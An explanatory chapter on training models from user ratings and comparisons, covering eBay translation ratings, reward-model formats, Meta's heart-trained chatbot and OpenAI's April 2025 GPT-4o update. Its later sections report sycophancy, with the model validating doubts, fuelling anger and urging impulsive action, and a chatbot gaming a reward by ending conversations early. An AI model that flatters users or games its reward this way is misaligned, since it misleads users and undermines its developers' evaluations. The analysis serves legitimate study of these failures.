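Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their agreement was only 0.12 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa is a strict measure for star ratings because it treats four stars against five as no better than one against five. But the annotators' average ratings also had almost no correlation with the users' averages (−0.05). Inconsistency among the annotators would weaken any correlation, so the users' ratings may not be the only reason it was so low.

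Another three annotators had the easier job of accepting or rejecting users' ratings. They agreed with one another more (0.45), and at least two of the three accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The sample was balanced, while the log consists mostly of high ratings, so the acceptable share of the whole log was probably larger.

One translated title that the expert annotators thought users had misjudged was for a packet of bean seeds in three varieties. Users gave it one star, while the experts' average was 4.66. But the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from one variety's name to another's, so the low rating may have been fairer than the experts thought.

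Factors other than the photo, the product and the purchase may also have distorted the star ratings. eBay didn't explain what each number of stars meant, and some users may not have understood English well enough to check the translation. The English titles were often strings of keywords, so a low rating could reflect a poor original.

### Training on the stars

Kreutzer and colleagues first used the star ratings as direct rewards in DPM, which weights the probability of each logged output by its rating. They added self-normalisation and a running baseline. BLEU fell slightly, from 28.38 to 28.19.

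They then shuffled the stars among the titles and trained again. In the small example log, this would give a1's four stars to b1 and b1's two stars to a1. Shuffling keeps the translations and the overall mix of ratings the same, but the ratings are no longer related to the titles they are attached to. BLEU was again 28.19, so the real ratings helped this method no more than random ones.

DPM gained nothing from the production system's translations, although simply imitating them raised BLEU by 3.6 points. This is probably because self-normalisation and the baseline remove most of the general tendency to reproduce logged outputs, leaving mainly the differences between ratings. DPM's learning rate was also a thousand times smaller than the one for imitation. DPM is therefore a fairly clean test of whether the star ratings help, because it had little opportunity to gain from anything else.

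### A higher predicted rating and worse translations

The reward model learned from 62,470 rated titles. On 6,942 others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with users' ratings, so it explained less than 2% of their variance. The average of its predictions almost matched the average rating, but a typical prediction was off by 0.32, or about 1.3 stars. The same design reached a correlation of 0.88 when it learned to predict sentence BLEU, so it could work when the scores followed from the text. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance and skew of the users' ratings.

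Training used the star model in the doubly controlled objective, which combines logged ratings with predictions for other outputs. It raised the predicted rating of the system's translations by 1.49 points, from 53.93 to 55.42 on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU hardly changed, at 28.41, but TER worsened from 57.58 to 64.25, or nearly seven more edits for every 100 words of reference.

Kreutzer looked for the cause by damaging the starting system's translations and scoring them again. Randomly shuffling the words in every title reduced BLEU to 4.87 but lowered the predicted rating by only 0.6 points, less than half the apparent 1.49-point improvement from training. Replacing the Spanish translation with the English original slightly raised the predicted rating, and an empty translation still scored 28.89.

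Kreutzer suspects that the many high ratings in the log made the reward model predict ratings that were too high. The lack of gibberish in a production log probably contributed too. An operator who judged the new system by its predicted rating would have released a worse translator. Scoring a few deliberately ruined translations with the reward model is a quick way to find this problem before training the translation system.

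### Why pseudo-references worked

Treating the five-star titles as pseudo-references raised BLEU by almost six points, to 34.35, but selecting titles by rating gave no clear advantage. A random subset of the same size, in which only 55% of the titles had five stars, gave 34.16, and using all the titles, whatever their rating, gave 34.47. The differences between these three systems were not statistically significant.

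The gain came from imitating the production system, which could already handle the brand names, missing verbs and rows of keywords in product titles when the starting system couldn't. Training on its translations passed on some of that ability, and eBay could have generated them without any user ratings. The two methods also gained about as much from these machine translations as from human ones. In a separate experiment with 62,162 human-translated titles, imitation reached 31.72 BLEU and the mixed objective 34.79.

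The ratings may still have a small benefit. More than half of the random subset also had five stars, so the two training sets differed less than they would have if the filter had removed most of the log. But the filter removed 42% of the titles, and any improvement in quality didn't make up for that loss.

The clicked titles gave much the same result. Training on all of them gave 34.39 BLEU. Training only on those that contained every word of the shopper's query gave 34.17, and training on a random subset gave 34.13. Every title in this log had a click, so the experiment can't show whether clicked titles were better than the ones shoppers ignored.

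### What the queries added

Query matching, which rewards a title for using the shopper's words, had some benefit. Kreutzer and colleagues tested it on 2,000 titles with logged queries and measured query recall, the share of query words that appear in the translated title.

| System | Query recall |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 45.96 |
| Mixed objective, human references | 51.89 |
| Mixed objective, rated titles | 62.92 |
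| Mixed objective, clicked titles | 63.21 |
| Production system (logged translations) | 65.33 |
| Query matching plus imitation | 68.12 |

The paper reports a 12-point improvement over the starting system, but the difference between its scores is 22 points. Using the mixed objective on the same clicked titles also gave about 17 of those points. The other five are the best estimate of the queries' contribution, and they put the new system ahead of the production system it was imitating. Human references improved recall much less, perhaps because translators and shoppers often choose different words for the same product.

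Training rewarded translations for matching queries, so a rise in query recall is not independent evidence of better translation. BLEU was 34.52, only 0.13 above the mixed objective on clicked titles. The 2018 paper calls this difference significant, but Kreutzer's later dissertation says it isn't. TER improved from 47.94 to 46.91, which is better evidence that the queries helped.

For a drill attachment, for example, the starting system wrote "adjuntos", the Spanish word for email attachments. After training with query matching, the system wrote "accesorio", as in one of the references. In a title for make-up brushes, the starting system had written "galletas", or biscuits, and the trained system correctly used "brochas". But it also translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution rather than make-up.

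### Were the ratings or the algorithms to blame?

To find out why training on the star ratings failed, Kreutzer and colleagues repeated it with simulated ratings. The starting system translated the 62,162 product titles that had human references, and each translation's sentence BLEU served as its rating. The table shows the change in BLEU from the starting system's 28.38.

| Training method | Simulated ratings | eBay stars |
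|---|---|---|
| DPM | +1.81 | −0.19 |
| DPM, shuffled ratings | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Doubly controlled | +2.73 | +0.03 |

With simulated ratings, DPM reached 30.19 and the doubly controlled objective 31.11, while shuffling the ratings brought DPM back to 28.20. The same algorithm could therefore learn from ratings of product titles when they were informative, which suggests that the problem was the star ratings.

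The simulation was easier, though, because its ratings had no noise and came from sentence BLEU, which is nearly the same measure as the BLEU used in the final test. If eBay's users cared about something that BLEU doesn't measure, their stars could be informative and still bring no gain on this test. The experts' ratings are evidence against that explanation, because they didn't correlate with the stars either, but the experts were not very reliable.

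The logs also came from different systems. The starting system had produced the translations in the simulated log, so DPM was adjusting outputs that the system was already likely to produce. On the star log, DPM had to learn from another system's outputs. The comparison is weaker still for the doubly controlled objective, because its learning rate was a thousand times smaller on the star log than in the simulation, while DPM's was the same in both.

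The algorithms do not always work, even with clean ratings. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran the simulation on French-English news, DPM scored 27.54, against 27.55 for the starting system, while the doubly controlled objective gained 0.65. A failure of DPM alone would therefore not be good evidence that the star ratings were at fault, and the product-title simulation is needed to support that conclusion.

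Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber had already tested the effect of noise, in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They used crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations to measure how much individual ratings differ from the average. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80. Adding this amount of noise to simulated ratings of TED talk translations reduced the gain from training by about 30%. Most kinds of skew reduced the gain by less than 10%, and rounding the ratings to six levels didn't reduce it at all.

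Ordinary human noise therefore probably isn't enough to explain what happened at eBay. In these simulations, errors were random and centred on the right score, and the system learned online from fresh ratings, which makes learning easier. The eBay stars were probably either much noisier than the crowd workers' ratings or only loosely related to translation quality. Biases such as the effect of a photo would fit the second possibility.

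Ratings collected under better conditions did work offline. In the study where 16 students rated 800 translations, DPM gained half a BLEU point. That study used a different language pair and different texts, so it doesn't settle what went wrong with the product titles. Heidelberg University's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lecture slides from the group behind the study, conjectures that the cause was a lack of reliable and valid feedback, which is the most likely explanation on the present evidence.

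### Two controls for any study of this kind

The shuffled ratings and the random subset were the most useful parts of the eBay study, and other studies can copy them with one or two extra training runs. Shuffling keeps the outputs, the range of ratings and the amount of training the same, so any advantage of the true ratings must come from how they match the outputs. For filtering, a random subset separates the effect of choosing good examples from the effect of training on that many examples. If Kreutzer and colleagues had compared the five-star system only with the starting system, they could have attributed a gain of six BLEU points to the stars.

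Researchers can make similar mistakes with current language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 29.1 percentage points when correct answers earned the reward, and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Information about which answers were correct can therefore account for only the other 7.7 points. Random rewards often produced no gain for models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families, so each model needs its own control run.

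Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: the training method may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or stronger models may produce fewer wrong answers that get rewarded by chance. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

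Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Two saved versions of the same OLMo model were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the later version gained more. Results also varied widely between runs. In one set of 16, the later version's accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single run with shuffled ratings could therefore be misleading, and eBay's two DPM results appear to come from single runs.

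Some methods do better than random rewards. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software agents with an extra reward based on comparisons of their attempts, which raised average accuracy from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random extra rewards in the same range gave 30.9%, so the gain seems to come from the comparisons.

Random subsets are just as hard to beat in some settings. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to pick 10,000 training examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Random selection averaged 40.7 over seven tasks. Three of the six selection methods tested on the full pool did worse, one by ten points. The best method scored 50.5. It picks examples whose internal representations in the model are similar to those of samples from the target task.

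If a system trained on the true ratings beats one trained on shuffled ratings, the ratings contain something useful, but this doesn't show that users were judging the translations. The system might have learned to favour the vocabulary of products with good photos. An operator can check this by shuffling ratings only within each product category. If training then works as well as it does with the true ratings, the useful information was about the categories rather than individual translations.

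## Do star ratings or pairwise comparisons make the better reward model?

eBay's star ratings were too unreliable to train a useful reward model. An operator could instead show people two outputs and ask which is better, as many developers of language models do. People often find this easier than choosing a number of stars, so one might expect it to produce better training data. In the experiments that have compared the two formats, it sometimes did and sometimes didn't.

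### What each format records

Suppose two users see both a1 and a2 from the example log. A strict user gives them three and four stars, and a lenient one gives them four and five. Both prefer a2. A comparison records only that preference, so it isn't affected by how strictly each user rates. With ratings, the operator has to correct for strictness by standardising. A comparison can also reveal a preference too slight to show up in star ratings, such as one between two translations that a user would give four stars each.

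A rating scores a translation on an absolute scale, which the operator needs to decide whether either of two translations is good enough to show. Collecting ratings also requires only one output per visit.

Some of the benefit of comparisons comes from showing users a second output rather than from asking them to compare. Users can only compare a1 with a2 if the system shows them a2, which deterministic logging would have kept hidden. Asking them for star ratings of both translations would also reveal a2's quality, so a fair test of the two formats has to use the same outputs for each.

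### The Bradley-Terry loss

Regression minimises the squared difference between each estimated reward and the rating. For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If y₁ is the output that the person preferred, training minimises

loss = mean of −log σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂))

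Suppose 75% of users prefer a2 to a1. The loss is then lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data perfectly, as do 6.10 and 5, or −1.90 and −3. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every score for an input doesn't change the loss, and that number can vary from input to input. DPO uses the same cancellation to get rid of V(x). If 75% of users also prefer b1 to b2, the model can give B's translations the same two scores as A's, even though users would give A's five and four stars and B's two and one.

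Pairwise comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant for each input, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. An operator can't average the scores to predict a star rating, or subtract them from users' ratings in a doubly robust estimate. The unknown constant matters less in training. GRPO, for example, cancels it by subtracting the average score of several outputs for the same input.

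The loss doesn't limit the size of the gap either. If only one person compared a1 with a2, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the model can become very confident from one opinion.

Comparing outputs for different inputs, such as a1 with b1, would determine the constants relative to each other. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons of outputs for the same input, but another reward model made the judgements. People may find it hard to say whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of a different sentence.

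### Rating and comparing the same TED translations

In their study of TED talks, Kreutzer and colleagues tested both formats on the same 800 translations. These came from two systems and formed 400 pairs, which the researchers chose for their similar lengths but very different automatic scores. Sixteen students rated the translations, and fourteen students compared the pairs, with the option to answer "no preference". The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to measure how often raters agreed with themselves.

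The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's ratings | 0.28 | not applicable |
| After also dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
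| After instead dropping the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters' average agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, though this difference could be due to chance. Students who made comparisons agreed with one another no more than those who gave ratings, and had trouble when the two translations were similar or similarly bad. Students who rated single translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error and to judge long sentences with one or two serious mistakes.

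Dropping inconsistent people helped ratings more than comparisons, but it left only eight of the sixteen who gave ratings and five of the fourteen who made comparisons. An operator can rarely select people this way, because few users judge the same output twice.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback. On new translations, the pairwise model's scores had a weaker rank correlation with TER (−0.13) than the regression model's (−0.22). This test favours regression because it ranks translations of different sentences against each other, and the pairwise model's Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across sentences.

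Training the translation system with the reward models is a fairer test. The system samples its own outputs during this training, so adding the same constant to the scores of all translations of a sentence only adds noise. The pairwise model raised BLEU from 27.0 to 27.8, and the regression model raised it to 28.1. Both beat direct training on the logged ratings, which gave 27.5.

The regression model's advantage of 0.3 BLEU is small but larger than the variation between three training runs. Dropping the inconsistent raters did not increase this advantage, even though agreement was much better without them.

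Both reward models also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic sentence BLEU scores, which an operator without references couldn't produce. This extra data may have suited regression better. In their simulations, Kreutzer and colleagues turned two sentence BLEU scores into a preference by applying σ to the difference. With BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, even a perfect translation then beats a worthless one with a probability of only 0.73. If they converted the extra data in the same way, the pairwise model learned mostly from preferences with probabilities close to 0.5.

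### HelpSteer2: both formats on chatbot replies

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made the first matched comparison of ratings and pairwise choices for chatbots, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each of two replies to a prompt on a five-step scale. They then chose the better reply and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Most pairs had at least three usable judgements. The researchers removed 10% of the pairs because the judgements differed too much, and a further 22% because the judgements averaged out to no preference.

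They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should give the better of two replies the higher score.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry, winner only | 92.7 |
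| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry, weighted | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators found the winner. Comparisons did about as well as ratings with this weighting and worse without it. Training on ratings first and weighted comparisons second gave the best result in the table.

Combining the two formats may work because each records information the other misses. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Deriving comparisons from the ratings, by treating the higher-rated reply as the preferred one, had worked less well in early experiments.

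The regression model's predictions mostly stayed within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering training data with a fixed threshold, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

These ratings were probably better than those in a product log, because the annotators saw both replies, while a user who sees one translation has nothing to compare it with. Seeing both replies may also be why the difference between two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference.

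RewardBench is a weak basis for choosing between reward models that score 93.0 and 92.7. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, calls the benchmark no longer relevant. The best models score above 95%, and some tasks contain clues unrelated to quality. In the mathematics tasks, for example, correct and incorrect answers are formatted differently.

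HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, each with a strength of preference. On RM-Bench, a harder test, the best Bradley-Terry model trained on this data reached 82.4%, against 77.3% for the same base model trained on HelpSteer2's comparisons. Models that write a critique before giving a score reached 84.2%, but they started from a different base model and need over a hundred times as much computation per judgement.

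Reward models that were more accurate on pairs didn't always produce better chatbots. One reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and the chatbot trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Another scored 79.9% on RM-Bench, but its chatbot scored 87.0 on Arena Hard. A small lead on a reward-model benchmark is therefore not enough to decide whether an operator should collect star ratings or pairwise comparisons.

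### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons separately. People rated single replies from a small chatbot on a scale of 1 to 7, and compared pairs of the same replies, with "equal" as an option. The table shows how the ratings and comparisons matched, as percentages of 500 pairs.

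| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Star ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Two unrelated sets of judgements with the same totals for each verdict would agree on about 33%. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

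Part of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format seems to alter the verdict about as often as changing the person does. The format still matters in some cases. In one example, people comparing two replies preferred the dense one because the other was dull, while those who rated it alone marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

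The format of the human evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies from a chatbot. Human judges then compared the chosen replies with those of a stronger model. The ratings-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 5.3 points, and the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When the judges rated replies one at a time, the gains were similar, at 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

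Tests such as RewardBench consist entirely of pairs, so they may favour models trained on comparisons. That makes it more impressive that regression performed about as well in the HelpSteer2 study.

### Using the strength of a preference

The weights of 1, 2 and 3 in HelpSteer2 are somewhat arbitrary. An alternative from Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, is to treat each grade as a probability. "Slightly better" could mean that 75% of people would prefer the first reply, and a tie that 50% would. With Z for this probability and d for the difference between the two scores, the loss is

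loss = −Z × log σ(d) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−d)

For a tie, the loss is lowest when d is 0, so ties train the model to give the two responses similar scores. The standard Bradley-Terry loss does not account for ties. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades reduce a model's capacity to fit noise if the grades match the population's preferences on average.

In their test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 76.7% on RewardBench when it was trained only on which reply won. Adding a tie option raised this to 80.2%, and using five grades raised it to 81.0%. A larger reward model generated the labels to meet the condition in the proof, which human labels may not meet. Replacing some of the clear preferences with ties had mixed effects. The model scored 76.6% with no ties, 75.5% when half the pairs were ties and 77.5% when three quarters were.

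In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the model learn thresholds that divide the possible values of d into one interval per grade. With three grades, the thresholds might be −0.5 and 0.5. For two replies with d = 1, the model then predicts that the first wins with probability 1 − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.62, the second wins with probability σ(−0.5 − 1) = 0.18, and they tie with probability 0.20.

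Afsharrad and colleagues tried this on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons with three base models and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations, so it is a reasonable choice but not clearly better than simpler ways of using the grades. It did much better than a Bradley-Terry model that ignored the grades, making 282 errors on RewardBench instead of 433.

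The paper also reports that the average gap between the two scores in these errors fell by 87%. This is less convincing, because the method keeps its thresholds small and may simply produce scores on a smaller scale. Still, the ordinary model sometimes scored the wrong reply 20 points higher, which corresponds to odds of about 500 million to one in that reply's favor.

Statisticians use the same technique for star ratings. The model gives each output one score, and four thresholds divide the scores into five star levels. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, whereas the formula (stars − 1) / 4 assumes that the step from one to two stars is as large as the step from four to five. But if all users share the same thresholds, the model doesn't correct for differences between strict and lenient raters.

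### When users give every answer the same score

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, June 2026) shows how little information a rating can carry. The study recorded the mouse movements and gaze of people who were asking chatbots about topics they had chosen. Users compared two answers side by side in 695 tasks and scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5 in another 641.

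The researchers tried to predict these judgements from the recordings and basic features of the text, such as its length. When two answers were shown side by side, their model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for reward models that read only the text. When answers were scored singly, it explained only about 5% of the variance in scores. Chang and colleagues attribute this to some people scoring everything higher than others do, and to people rarely changing their score within a session.

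Both formats gave weak predictions, and the gap between them is smaller than it looks. When both answers win about equally often, an accuracy of 64% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.28, or about 8% of the variance.

Standardising the scores could correct the first problem but not the second. If someone gives every answer four stars, subtracting their average leaves no variation. Chang and colleagues noticed that the scores rarely changed, so they added a question that made users choose between the current answer and the previous one. This introduced a new bias towards the current answer, which users chose 70% of the time. The two answers were also replies to different questions, so the preference could reflect the question as much as the answer.

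### When to use each format

Ratings are better when the product shows one output at a time, or when the operator needs to know whether an output is good enough to release. They work best when the same people rate many outputs and use most of the scale, as the students in the TED study did. Paid annotators can meet these conditions more easily than customers.

Comparisons are better when most people give the same score to everything, or when each person gives too few ratings to standardise. They also suit a system whose outputs are all fairly good, because small differences disappear on a five-point scale. The evidence from HelpSteer2 favours also asking how strong each preference is, if the operator can. Annotators who are already comparing two replies can rate them with little extra work, and the ratings give the reward model an absolute scale.

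A reward model trained on comparisons can still score one reply at a time. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, uses comparisons to train one model that scores single replies and another that takes two replies as input. Only the first guides reinforcement learning, but both help to evaluate the result. One reason to prefer single scores is that scoring eight replies takes eight judgements, while comparing every pair takes 28. *IRPM* (2026) therefore uses comparisons to train a model that judges one reply at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also trains on comparisons, but its model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a single reply.

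An operator usually can't turn an existing log of star ratings into useful comparisons. Under deterministic logging, each input has only one output, so there is nothing to pair it with. If the system changed and the log contains two translations of the same input, a1 and a2, different users probably rated them. If a lenient user gave a1 four stars and a strict user gave a2 three, the comparison would favor a1 even if both users would have preferred a2. To avoid this problem, the operator has to show both translations to the same person.

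## What happens when a chatbot is trained to win users' approval?

eBay's star ratings had almost nothing to do with translation quality, so training on them achieved little. Chatbot users' reactions are easier to learn from, which creates a different problem. A chatbot can win approval by being more useful, but also by being warmer, by agreeing with the user or by hiding its mistakes. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they trained chatbots on such reactions.

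### Meta's heart model

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* chose hearts over the thumbs buttons partly because hearts predicted who would keep using the chatbot. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

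Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a random sample of a million replies would contain about 1,000 with hearts. Meta instead put together a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. It then trained a classifier to predict whether the user gave a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it.

The classifier's scores are far too high to read as probabilities in ordinary traffic. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training set and 1 to 999 in traffic, so the sampling multiplied the odds by 999 / 9 = 111. To undo this, an operator divides:

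odds in traffic = predicted odds / 111

A predicted 10% then means about 0.1% in traffic, and a predicted 50% means about 0.9%. The correction doesn't change which reply ranks higher, but it matters when an operator averages scores to forecast hearts, because the 50% reply should count nine times as much as the 10% reply, not five times.

Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the classifier learned to predict how often people press the heart, which depends on habit as well as satisfaction. Suppose a correct answer about train times pleases 90% of users, and one in 1,000 of those users gives it a heart. A warm farewell pleases only 60%, but one in 200 of those users gives it a heart. The farewell then gets hearts from 0.3% of all users and the answer about train times from 0.09%, so the classifier should score the farewell more than three times as high.

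The classifier scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely reward them. Filtering the training data for safety hardly helped with the refusals.

Meta also checked the classifier against live tests of ten versions of the chatbot. The classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier can forecast hearts for a version developed for other reasons, but weaker evidence that it can do so for one trained to raise the score, because such training favors responses that a reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

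### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both from models trained on annotators' comparisons. The heart classifier's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

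| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts. The 28% gain is much more certain than the smaller one, whose 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

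The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, but the loss clearly grew with the heart weight. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights. The paper's claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety is therefore somewhat overstated.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

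Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. But if people give hearts because they are leaving, a chatbot won't get more hearts by saying goodbye early. The 28% gain doesn't show whether early goodbyes increase hearts, because the warmer tone could account for all of it.

The way Meta combined the rewards may have made the goodbyes worse. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the chatbot's replies when it was trained on the heart prompts. The paper suggests rewarding hearts in future only when the reply also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye in reply to a hello would then get no reward.

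### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

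The update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The company believed they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the reward weights or reports a test without the thumbs signal,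 so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from that signal.

Changes to a reward that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a reply that corrects the user and 0.5 for one that agrees. A change that adds 0.12 to the agreeable reply brings it to 0.62, so the correction still scores higher. Three such changes bring it to 0.86, and the agreeable reply then scores higher, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

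OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to pass. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

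Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. The company also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

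### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from the same KL-penalised optimum that underlies DPO and DRO, in which an output's probability is multiplied by exp(reward / τ) and then rescaled. If all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another, the result is simple:

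odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(gap / τ)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and the gap is 0.2. If the penalty strength τ is 0.5, training raises the rate to 27%. If τ is 0.1, the rate rises to 65%. A slight preference in the ratings can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. If correcting earns the higher reward, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

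Real rewards vary among agreeable replies and among corrections. Under strong training, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can make the chatbot agree more often, even if corrections score better on average.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When a chatbot wrote several replies and the one with the highest reward score was kept, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

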